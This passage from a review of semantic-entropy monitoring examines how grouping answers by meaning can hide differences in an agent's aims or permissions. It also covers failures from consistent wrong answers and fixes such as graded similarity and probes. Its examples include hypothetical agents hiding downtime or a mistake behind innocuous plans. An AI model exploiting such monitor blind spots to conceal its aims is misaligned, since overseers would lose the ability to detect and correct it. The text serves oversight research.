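Liang and colleagues tested how much these losses matter for one property, whether an answer is correct. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three question sets: TriviaQA, PopQA (short questions about particular people and things) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). They took each model's most likely answers to 3,000 questions from each set and trained a small classifier to predict which answers were wrong.

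Liang and colleagues sorted the most likely answer and 20 sampled answers into meaning groups by mutual entailment. They first gave the classifier eight features of these groups, such as their entropy and the size of the largest. They then added features of the token probabilities, then the hidden state, and finally measurements of the separate components. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models.

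| Features available to the classifier | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning groups | 0.879 | 0.908 | 0.787 |
| … and token probabilities | 0.890 | 0.911 | 0.792 |
| … and hidden state | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.793 |
| … and component measurements | 0.904 | 0.931 | 0.794 |

Average AUROC rises in the predicted order, but only slightly. The total gain from meaning groups to component measurements was largest for an instruction-tuned Qwen model, at almost 0.04 on TriviaQA and PopQA, and never exceeded 0.02 for the other two models. For individual models, adding features lowered AUROC in 3 of the 27 steps. The larger feature sets included everything in the smaller ones, so those drops must come from how the classifiers learned.

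On this evidence, an overseer who just wants to catch wrong trivia answers loses little by looking only at the groups. Liang and colleagues also examined the differences in wording that grouping discards. Depending on the model, 59% to 67% of TriviaQA questions had sampled answers that were worded differently but fell in the same group. This variation was only weakly correlated with whether the answer was correct.

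This doesn't tell us much about aims, permissions or endorsement. Whether a trivia answer is correct barely depends on its wording, so grouping should lose less information about correctness than about any other property. Both of the agent's database plans could correctly describe what will happen, and training a classifier to predict correctness would not teach it to distinguish them. Liang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the gaps matter for anything beyond correctness.

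### When agreement is the alarm

Min and colleagues use the groups to look for unusual agreement, which reverses the effect of each error. Their audit covers five models, including GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, and twelve sensitive topics. Each topic has ten prompts for each of three perspectives (for vaccination, these are advocacy, scepticism and uncertainty), making 360 prompts in total. Each model answered every prompt six times. GPT-4o-mini then judged which answers entailed each other, and Min and colleagues grouped the answers assuming that sameness is transitive.

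The audit flags a model on a prompt if its six answers have low entropy and its typical answer differs from those of at least 60% of the other models, which here means at least three of the four. It then ranks the flags by a suspicion score from 0 to 100, which gives 40% of the weight to the uniformity of the model's answers and 60% to disagreement with the other models. The audit flagged 14 of the 1,800 combinations of model and prompt, and these covered nine of the twelve topics.

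One flag with the maximum score came from a question about whether philosophical principles could justify uncertainty about vaccines. Mistral-7B consistently answered that there are no valid philosophical arguments for such uncertainty, while the other models mentioned scepticism and the precautionary principle. This is a real disagreement between models that a reviewer would want to see.

The audit might miss many cases like this, because the entropy threshold requires all six answers to land in one group, and a single false split hides a uniform model. If the judge compares the first answer with the other five and misses each true match 10% of the time, independently, six answers with the same meaning stay together only 59% of the time. If it misses 20%, roughly the rate for short answers in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, they stay together 33% of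 the time. Real errors are probably clustered, so more batches would stay whole than these figures suggest. But answers in this audit could run to 1,000 tokens, and long answers contain more details that could lead the judge to split them wrongly.

The low number of flags is therefore hard to interpret. These models may rarely give uniform answers on sensitive topics, or the judge may rarely classify six long answers as the same.

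Min and colleagues tested the audit on planted opinions, and the results are somewhat reassuring. They fine-tuned four models on 100 questions about a public figure, all with negative answers, mixed with 100 unrelated questions. The audit then flagged between 71% and 100% of the test prompts about that figure, depending on the model. The judge can evidently recognize uniformity when a model has a strong and simple attitude, but the test doesn't show how well it would do when the attitude is subtler.

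A false merge does less harm here. If five answers argue for a policy and one argues against it, correct grouping gives an entropy of 0.45, and the audit doesn't flag the model. Merging all six gives 0, so the audit may flag the model, but a reviewer who reads all six answers will find the exception. The mistake wastes some of the reviewer's time, whereas nobody reviews a uniform model that the audit fails to flag.

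The audit also uses entailment to decide whether one model's typical answer differs from another's. This can create false splits between models, because two long answers may not entail each other if they emphasize different things. That may have happened in one flagged case about Tesla's pricing, where Mistral-7B described the cars as premium products while other models stressed competitive and changing prices. Both descriptions could be true. A high disagreement score can therefore mean that the models contradict each other or only that their answers emphasize different things.

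### When agreement is permission to act

Chejarla studies systems that compare a model's answer with one or two others, act on it if they all agree, and otherwise pass the case to a person. One comparison answer comes from the same model given a different prompt, for example with the options of a multiple-choice question in reverse order. The other comes from a model from another family.

The study ran eight models on 6,000 questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Its main version compares numbers, option letters or lightly normalized strings. This wrongly separates some short text answers that mean the same thing. For example, "Yale" and "Yale University" count as disagreement, so a person has to review a good answer.

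Chejarla then switched the two short-text tasks to mutual entailment. This should have repaired such splits, but the detection of wrong answers got slightly worse, with AUROC on those tasks falling from 0.837 to 0.820 for the system with two checks. Over all six tasks, that system beat semantic entropy with ten samples by 2.3 points under either relation.

The more sensible relation may do worse because of wrong merges, which made up 8% of the audited merges, though Chejarla didn't test how these affected each method. It may also do worse because changes in wording are themselves a sign of a shaky answer, so ignoring them loses useful information. Liang and colleagues found a weak correlation between wording and correctness, which counts somewhat against the second explanation, but they used different models.

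The effect of a wrong merge probably depends on where it happens. This system compares each check only with the answer it is about to act on, so a wrong merge matters only if it involves that answer. Semantic entropy over ten samples uses all the groups, and one wrong merge can change the sizes of several. But a single wrong merge can do more damage in this system, because it can hide a disagreement that should have stopped an action. This happens if the system is about to use "kiwi", the check returns "kiwano", and the judge treats them as the same.

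Chejarla's rule for dates has such a loss by design. A missing month or day matches anything, so "2000" agrees with both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, even though those dates don't agree with each other. None of the study's tasks used dates, but in a system that schedules payments, this rule would let an answer with a specific day pass when the check supports only the year.

### Right and wrong answers in one group

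One way to look for false merges is to count groups that contain both a right and a wrong answer. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* does this with five variants of a Llama model, each made by training a small set of extra weights on the same data. Each variant judges whether each pair of answers gives the same answer to the question. This test is looser than mutual entailment because the variants can ignore details that aren't needed to answer the question. Under the study's main rule, two answers match only if all five variants judge them to be the same.

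The study counted the mixed groups on 500 of CoQA's questions about passages. It compared the main rule with three others.

| Grouping rule | Average groups per question | Questions with a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| All five variants must say yes | 2.83 | 38% |
| One variant is enough, and chains merge | 1.32 | 62% |
| Embeddings, similarity threshold 0.8 | 3.22 | 31% |
| Embeddings, similarity threshold 0.5 | 1.46 | 66% |

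Looser rules produced fewer groups and more mixed ones. Even when all five variants had to agree, the rate of mixed groups was 38%, but most of that came from marking errors. The software counted an answer as right only if it matched a single reference string. Of 40 affected questions inspected under the main rule, 31 had mixed groups only because the string was too narrow, such as "5" where the model wrote "Five". The judge had grouped those answers correctly.

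Seven of the 40 were real merges of answers that differed in how specific they were, such as "a friend of his" and "a man named Stephens". The remaining two were too long to classify. If the sample is typical, about 7% of all the questions had a real merge of this kind, but with only 40 inspected, the true figure could plausibly be from 3% to 12%.

Whether such a merge matters again depends on the purpose. Someone testing reading comprehension may accept both answers about the friend. An investigator who asks an agent who had access to a file can act on a name but not on "a colleague".

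The count also misses some merges. A group isn't mixed if the judge has merged two different wrong answers, or two right answers that differ in a way the marking doesn't cover. Many value-relevant distinctions fall outside the marking. For example, if the marker checks only for "yes", an agent can answer "May I read the logs?" correctly with a plain yes or with a yes that goes on to assume permission to delete them.

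### Agreement on a wrong answer

A monitor can also miss a problem even when it groups answers perfectly. If a model gives the same wrong dose ten times, all ten answers belong in one group and the entropy is correctly zero. Low entropy shows that the answers agree, but they can still be false or unsafe.

Chejarla found that when a model's most likely answer was wrong, a fresh sample from the same model repeated that answer between 41% and 77% of the time, depending on the task, with the highest rate on multiple-choice science questions. All ten samples agreed on about two-thirds of questions. Of these agreed answers, 6.3% were wrong, and they made up about a fifth of all errors. Bad merges can't explain this result, because the figures come from the version of the study that compared numbers, letters and strings without entailment.

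A model from another family repeated the wrong answer less often (19% to 44% of the time) than the same model did with a different prompt (27% to 55%). But the system with two checks acted on 16% of all errors. The five Llama variants in the credal study are less independent than separate models because they share nearly all their weights. According to the study, mistakes learned by the underlying model can survive even when every variant agrees.

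Agreement is no better as a sign of harm. The credal study gave its models 250 harmful requests and 250 ordinary ones, and recorded how often the five variants agreed firmly enough on the first token for the system to commit to an answer. With the Gemma model, the system committed on 97% of the harmful requests and 38% of the ordinary ones. It committed to refusing the harmful requests, so the agreement was appropriate. But an overseer who treats uncertainty as a sign of danger would find less uncertainty on the harmful requests than on the ordinary ones.

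Bad merges and consistent errors both give a reassuring score, but they need different remedies. A better grouping rule could separate the two database plans, but it wouldn't help with ten identical wrong doses. A second model might give the right dose, but the same grouping rule would still merge its plans despite their different aims. An overseer who reads all ten answers will see a merged difference, but needs some outside knowledge of the right answer to recognize a consistent error.

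Hidden states might help with consistent errors. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, hidden states helped most when a model was confident and wrong. In one of their examples, a small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, but its hidden state was close to those associated with uncertainty. The overall gains were small, however, and an overseer who can only query a model through a company's website can't read its hidden states.

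### How often do value-relevant merges happen?

None of these four studies measured how often a judge merges answers that differ in a value-relevant way. Liang and colleagues predicted correctness, the credal study compared answers with reference strings, and Min and colleagues counted flags. Chejarla's rater looked for clearly wrong merges and accepted merges where one answer only added a qualifier.

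An overseer needs the missing figure, which is the share of pairs differing in an important way that end up merged. The audit's 8% can't replace it, because it is the share of merged pairs that were clearly wrong to merge. In Chejarla's data, the judge merged 9,812 of 297,463 pairs, so about 785 merges were clearly wrong if the audited sample was typical. If every pair the judge kept apart did differ, it wrongly merged only about 0.3% of the differing pairs.

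Most of those pairs were probably easy to tell apart, such as the names of two unrelated cities. The error rate could be far higher for answers that look alike but differ in what they permit or intend. Even a judge that applied the strict test perfectly would merge any plans that are true in exactly the same situations.

An overseer needs to know both that rate and how often a model's samples differ in these ways. A judge that merges every such difference does little harm if an agent's plans almost never vary in their aims, but even a fairly careful judge could hide many cases if the plans often vary. Both rates will depend on the model and the task, so figures from trivia questions are unlikely to establish either one for an agent with access to a company's files.

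## What could replace a yes-or-no test of same meaning?

An overseer who doubts mutual entailment can instead have software score how similar two answers are, group answers more carefully, compare answers only with respect to a stated question, compare the structure of commands, or read the model's hidden states. The table shows how each alternative deals with the three weaknesses of mutual entailment.

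| Alternative | Broken chains of matches | Dependence on context | Hyperintensional differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded similarity, no groups | Solved | Only if the similarity measure uses the context | Only if the similarity measure registers them |
| Stricter grouping | Partly solved | Not solved | Not solved |
| Same answer to a stated question | Solved if software classifies each output separately | Partly solved | Solved for differences that somebody asks about |
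| Structural comparison of commands | Solved | Not solved | Not solved for aims or reasons |
| Probe on hidden states | Depends on its training labels | Depends on its training labels | Depends on its training labels |

### Graded similarity without groups

Cheng and Vlachos (2024), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation with Similarity-Sensitive Entropy*, borrow a formula from ecology, where it measures biodiversity in a way that counts ten closely related species as less diverse than ten unrelated ones. Let pᵢ be the probability of answer i, and let Sᵢⱼ be the similarity of answers i and j, from 0 to 1, with every answer fully similar to itself. The entropy is

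H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln(Σⱼ pⱼSᵢⱼ)

The inner sum is the average similarity between answer i and an answer drawn at random from the model. If different wordings always have similarity 0, the formula gives ordinary entropy over wordings. If answers have similarity 1 within a meaning group and 0 across groups, it gives semantic entropy.

Suppose a model describes the risk of an operation as low, moderate or high, each with probability 1/3, and that the answers have these similarities:

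| | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Moderate | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The average similarity is (1 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.67 for "low", 0.80 for "moderate" and 0.60 for "high". The entropy is therefore

−(ln 0.67 + ln 0.80 + ln 0.60)/3 = (0.41 + 0.22 + 0.51)/3 = 0.38.

A yes-or-no judge that accepts similarities above 0.5 would match "low" with "moderate" and "moderate" with "high", but not "low" with "high". Grouping the answers by comparing each one with a group's first member would then give an entropy of 0 if "moderate" came first and 0.64 otherwise. The graded formula gives 0.38 in every order. Because it averages over pairs without forming groups, it doesn't need similarity to be transitive.

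In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) make a similar complaint, that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as from "house". They put the similarities between answers into a matrix, scale it so that the diagonal adds up to 1, and compute its von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics equal to −Σ λ ln λ over the matrix's eigenvalues λ. The eigenvalues behave like the probabilities of separate meanings. Ten identical answers give one eigenvalue of 1 and an entropy of zero, while ten completely unrelated answers give ten eigenvalues of 0.1 and an entropy of 2.30. Nikitin and colleagues prove that for any division of the answers into non-overlapping groups, some matrix of this kind gives exactly the semantic entropy.

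The formula fails if an eigenvalue is negative, which can happen with raw yes-or-no verdicts. If A matches B and B matches C but A doesn't match C, the eigenvalues are 0.80, 0.33 and −0.14. Nikitin and colleagues avoid this by treating the answers as points on a graph and letting similarity spread along the links between them, as heat spreads through metal. A setting t controls how far it spreads. For three answers in a chain with links of weight 1, the eigenvalues are proportional to 1, e⁻ᵗ and e⁻³ᵗ, so the entropy is 0.71 when t is 1 and 0.19 when t is 3. As t grows, the entropy approaches zero, the value that merging by chain would give. Nikitin and colleagues warn against large values of t and describe a way to choose it without labelled data.

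Across 60 combinations of model and dataset, the method usually predicted wrong answers better than semantic entropy did. For Llama 2 70B Chat, AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.87 on a set of biomedical questions. For Falcon 40B on questions from a search engine, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.76.

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, got a less favourable result for the same method. On their question-answering tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the version that uses only the heat-like spreading did worse than the counting version of semantic entropy. Their own method scores a batch of n answers as

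−(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(fᵢⱼ/τ)

where fᵢⱼ is the similarity of two answers and τ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. The logarithm limits the influence of one peculiar answer. The scores can be negative, so they are useful for ranking batches but can't replace entropies in a rule with a fixed threshold. This method did best on average over five question-answering datasets, and also on two summarization and two translation datasets. Nguyen and colleagues did not test it on answers of several sentences, which are what an overseer of agents mostly has to compare.

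One drawback of dropping the groups, as *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) points out, is that kernel language entropy provides no representative responses, so a reviewer who sees a high score doesn't know which answers to read. The inner sum in the ecological formula partly solves this, because it ranks answers by how unusual they are. In the example above, "high" has the lowest average similarity, so the software could show it first. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) keeps groups but makes them less strict. It forms them from embeddings, with an adjustable limit on how far apart their members can be, and then lets an answer that lies between two meanings count partly towards each.

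### What the similarity measure ignores

Graded similarity solves the problem of chains, but it can only register differences that affect the similarity scores. Take the ten plans in which eight aim to migrate a database and two aim to take the site offline. Grouping by aim gives an entropy of 0.50. With the ecological formula, the result depends on how similar the measure considers the two kinds of plan:

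| Similarity between the two kinds of plan | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 |

The two plans use almost the same words, so their embeddings would probably be very similar. An overseer with an alarm threshold of 0.4 would then miss the difference, just as it would if the plans had been in one group.

The published measures also ignore some differences by design. Cheng and Vlachos replace negative similarities between embeddings with zero. They note that they ignore antonymy, which could cause the negative values. Nikitin and colleagues use a broad notion of relatedness. They link two answers by weighting each direction of the pair 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. "I refused because the request was illegal" and "I refused because a reviewer would see my answer" are neutral in both directions, so their link is half as strong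 as the link between two answers with the same meaning.

Choosing a similarity measure that fits the purpose can make a large difference. Cheng and Vlachos tested whether uncertainty could predict how many words in names a translation system would get right. A measure based on general embeddings had a rank correlation with success of 0.24 for translations from Estonian and 0.26 for translations from Nepali. A measure that compared only the names raised these to 0.50 and 0.47. The improvement isn't surprising, since the same calculation defined both similarity and success. But an overseer who cares about permissions can do the same, and should measure similarity in permissions.

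The formulas accept any similarity scores, so software can compute the scores by taking into account context such as the question, speaker and date. If it compares only the sentences themselves, the graded score will fail in the same cases as the groups.

### The cost of finer distinctions

Making the measure more sensitive, by lowering the similarities between answers, can raise the scores of harmless batches as well. *Similarity-Sensitive Entropy under Representation Change and Inference* (2026) proves that raising any of the similarities can only lower the entropy or leave it unchanged, so lowering them can't reduce any batch's score. In the extreme case, every difference in wording counts fully, and the monitor just counts strings again.

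Longer answers move grouping towards this extreme even if the test stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the length of a model's answers and the number of meaning groups. Once ten answers form ten groups, the entropy is 2.30 whether the model gave ten different recommendations or phrased one recommendation in ten ways. An overseer would see an alarm on every question and soon stop reading the alarms.

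A useful measure may need to be sensitive to very small differences in similarity. Cheng and Vlachos found that random translations of the same sentence often had embedding similarities above 0.8, which made it hard to distinguish good batches from bad ones. They therefore raised each similarity to a power, and chose the power that worked best on separate data. For English to German, the power was about 400, which turns a similarity of 0.99 into 0.02. Ten translations that were all 0.99 similar to one another would have an entropy of 0.01 before this change and 2.16 after it.

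In their tests, the adjustment raised the rank correlation between uncertainty and estimated translation quality from 0.30 to 0.49, compared with 0.37 for ordinary entropy. It worked because the scores only had to rank sentences by difficulty. A monitor with a fixed threshold would need a new threshold after every such change. A finer measure helps only if it raises scores more for batches with an important difference than for harmless ones, so an overseer has to test it on both.

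### Better ways to form groups

An overseer who wants to keep readable groups can require every pair in a group to match. Then "low risk" and "high risk" can't end up in the same group just because each matches "moderate risk". For the five answers about the two drugs, this rule gives two pairs and a single answer, with an entropy of 1.05, whatever order the answers come in.

Under this rule, the result can still depend on the order of the answers. With four answers in a chain, the software may form two pairs, for an entropy of 0.69, or pair the middle two and leave the ends alone, for 1.04. The rule also makes false splits much more likely. Keeping ten equivalent answers together takes 45 correct verdicts, instead of the nine needed when the software checks only the first member. If each verdict were independently right 92.7% of the time, the group would stay whole in about 3% of cases,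 compared with about half with the first-member check.

Kaur and colleagues average over a group's members, so one bad verdict need not decide the outcome. They suspect that the older method sometimes puts irrelevant answers in a group because it compares each answer with only one member. But their rule also accepts one-way entailment, which allows more false merges.

Another option is correlation clustering, which divides the answers into groups so as to violate the fewest verdicts. The software counts one violation for each matching pair it separates and one for each non-matching pair it puts together. Finding the best division is hard for a large collection, but ten answers can be divided in only 115,975 ways, so a computer can check them all.

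This works well against isolated mistakes. Suppose six answers mean the same thing and the judge misses one of the 15 matching pairs. Keeping all six together violates one verdict, while moving either answer of the missed pair into its own group violates four. So the software keeps them together whatever order the answers come in, whereas the rule that checks only the first member splits them in a third of the orders. The software also keeps two groups of five apart when the judge wrongly matches one pair across them, because merging the groups would violate 24 verdicts and separating them violates one.

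Gradual differences are harder to handle. Grouping the low, moderate and high answers together violates one verdict, and so does separating either the low or the high answer from the other two. The rule therefore gives no reason to prefer any of these groupings. Nobody seems to have tested the rule for semantic entropy, although it needs no new judge and very little computing.

Software can report two groupings by meaning, one cautious and one generous, instead of choosing one. The system in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* acts only on the cautious groups, which all five variants of its model accept. The study uses the generous groups to show how uncertain the grouping is.

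An overseer could use the gap between a cautious score and a generous one to decide when a person should review the answers. For the three risk answers, the cautious score, which requires every pair to match, gives an entropy of 0.64, while the generous score, which merges answers linked by a chain of matches, gives 0. If the alarm threshold lies between the two, the software could send the batch to a person instead of choosing one score. This proposal doesn't help if every judge treats the two database plans as equivalent, because both scores are then zero.

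### The same answer to a stated question

The most direct way to preserve a distinction is to ask about it. Under a question-relative test, two outputs match if the overseer's written question has the same answer for both. The table applies four such questions to ten invented plans that all involve migrating the database and taking the site offline for an hour.

| Question | Answers in the ten plans | Entropy (nats) |
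|---|---|---|
| What will the agent do? | Migrate the database: 10 | 0 |
| What is it trying to achieve? | A migrated database: 8; downtime: 2 | 0.50 |
| Does it think it already has permission? | Yes: 6; no, it will ask first: 4 | 0.67 |
| How sure is it that no data will be lost? | Certain: 9; fairly sure: 1 | 0.33 |

A single score for the whole plan would mix these differences or lose them. Separate scores show the overseer how the plans differ, and each question can have its own threshold. A fifth question could cover what the agent recommends to its user, which may differ from what it plans to do itself.

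To avoid broken chains, the judge has to assign each output separately to an answer from a fixed list, instead of comparing outputs in pairs. Some cases are still vague, because there is no sharp line between "fairly sure" and "certain", but a borderline output can't join two groups.

The judge still needs context to work out what "it" or "the old server" refers to. But the method can preserve hyperintensional differences, since the question about aims has different answers for the two kinds of database plan.

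Researchers have tested this idea only in simple forms. In the credal study, judges decide whether two outputs give the same answer to a short factual question. *SAGE* (2026) combines a graded similarity between texts with a check on whether their final answers are equivalent. A setting c controls how much the answer check matters, from c = 0, where texts with different answers count as completely separate, to c = 1, where only the similarity of the texts matters. *SAGE* uses the resulting entropy as a target for training models to express uncertainty in words.

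Nobody seems to have tested whether separate questions about permission, aim, recommendation and confidence work on an agent's plans, so this use of the method is still a proposal. A test would need human-labelled pairs of plans, some differing in only one of these respects and others only in wording. The results may well vary between questions. A plan usually states what it recommends, but readers often have to infer its aim from emphasis, and careful readers may disagree. The possible answers should therefore include "unclear".

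Asking more questions also produces more false alarms. If each of four questions independently raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless batches, about 19% of harmless batches will trigger at least one. The method also misses any distinction that nobody thought to ask about. An overseer still needs to read some complete outputs, partly to find out which questions are missing.

### Comparing commands and code

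Tool calls have an exact structure, so software can compare them without judging what a sentence means. Ye and colleagues found that entailment was a poor way to group function calls, and they did better by parsing each call into a tree and matching the trees. Tree matching is transitive and requires neither an NLI model nor a threshold.

Tree matching improved the grouping of sampled calls, but a simpler score was still slightly better than semantic entropy at finding wrong calls. The simpler score adds up how improbable the tokens were in the model's single most likely call. Across all four tasks combined, it had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.74 for semantic entropy with tree matching.

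Ye and colleagues explain why. When a model writes a function call, it gives its chosen tokens an average probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 for ordinary answers to questions, so ten samples often contain the same call even when it is wrong. In one example, a model looking up the price of a Rodin sculpture adds an unneeded year, 1882. The word "year" has a noticeably lower probability than its neighbours, but every sample contains the same mistake. At a higher temperature or with 30 samples, tree matching caught up with the simpler score on requests that the available functions could satisfy.

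Whole programs are harder to compare than single calls. "x + x" and "2 * x" have different syntax trees but give the same result for any number, so structural matching would produce a false split. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, but software can run two programs on a fixed set of inputs and match them if their outputs agree. This test is transitive for the same reason as a fixed list of questions, and it also misses any difference it doesn't test for. A program that deletes files on one date will match a harmless program that otherwise behaves the same way, unless the tests include that date.

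Structural comparison also leaves out everything outside the command. An agent that deletes a log to save space and one that deletes it to hide a mistake may issue the same command. To tell them apart, an overseer has to look at what the agents wrote beforehand, perhaps by asking what each agent was trying to do.

### Probes on hidden states

Sampling ten answers also takes far more compute than generating one. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) reduce the compute needed by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden state. They first compute the semantic entropy of each training question in the usual way and label it as high or low. They then fit the probe to the hidden state from a single answer to each question. Once trained, the probe can be used without sampling more answers.

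The probes predicted the labels fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 on short answers, depending on the model and the questions. They also worked on the hidden state from just before the model began to answer. Kossen and colleagues also gave Llama-2-7B a passage that contained the answers. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages.

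The probes detected wrong answers less well than semantic entropy computed from samples. But they beat probes trained directly on correctness by 2 to 11 points of AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of question. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from a hidden state because it is a fact about the model, while correctness depends partly on the outside world.

These probes don't need anyone to mark answers as right or wrong, so training them takes little work, but their only information about sameness comes from the judge that grouped the answers. If the judge splits equivalent answers at random, a large enough training set can partly average out the noise, but it can't average out consistent errors. For example, a judge that often fails to match "20" with "twenty" will give high-entropy labels to many questions about numbers, and the probe may learn to predict high uncertainty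 whenever a question asks for a number.

Kossen and colleagues found a related shortcut. On the biomedical questions, even the early layers of Llama-2-7B gave very good predictions, probably because many of these questions call for a yes or a no, which limits how far the answers can differ. A probe could therefore score well just by recognizing the type of question.

False merges train the probe to ignore a difference. If the judge puts all ten database plans in one group, the label is "low" even when two of the plans are meant to cause downtime. The hidden states may well contain information about that intent, just as the hidden states studied by Liang and colleagues sometimes reflected uncertainty when the sampled answers agreed. But the probe is trained to predict "low", and more examples labeled this way make it match the judge more closely.

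An overseer could train a probe on different labels, such as people's answers to the question about aims. If an agent's aim is a fact about the model, as uncertainty is, there is some reason to hope that the probe would work on new tasks. But if the labels are based on the text, the probe would still be trained only on aims that a reader can detect. To find aims that an agent never writes down, developers would need cases where they know the aim some other way, such as by having trained a model to seek downtime and describe it as maintenance.
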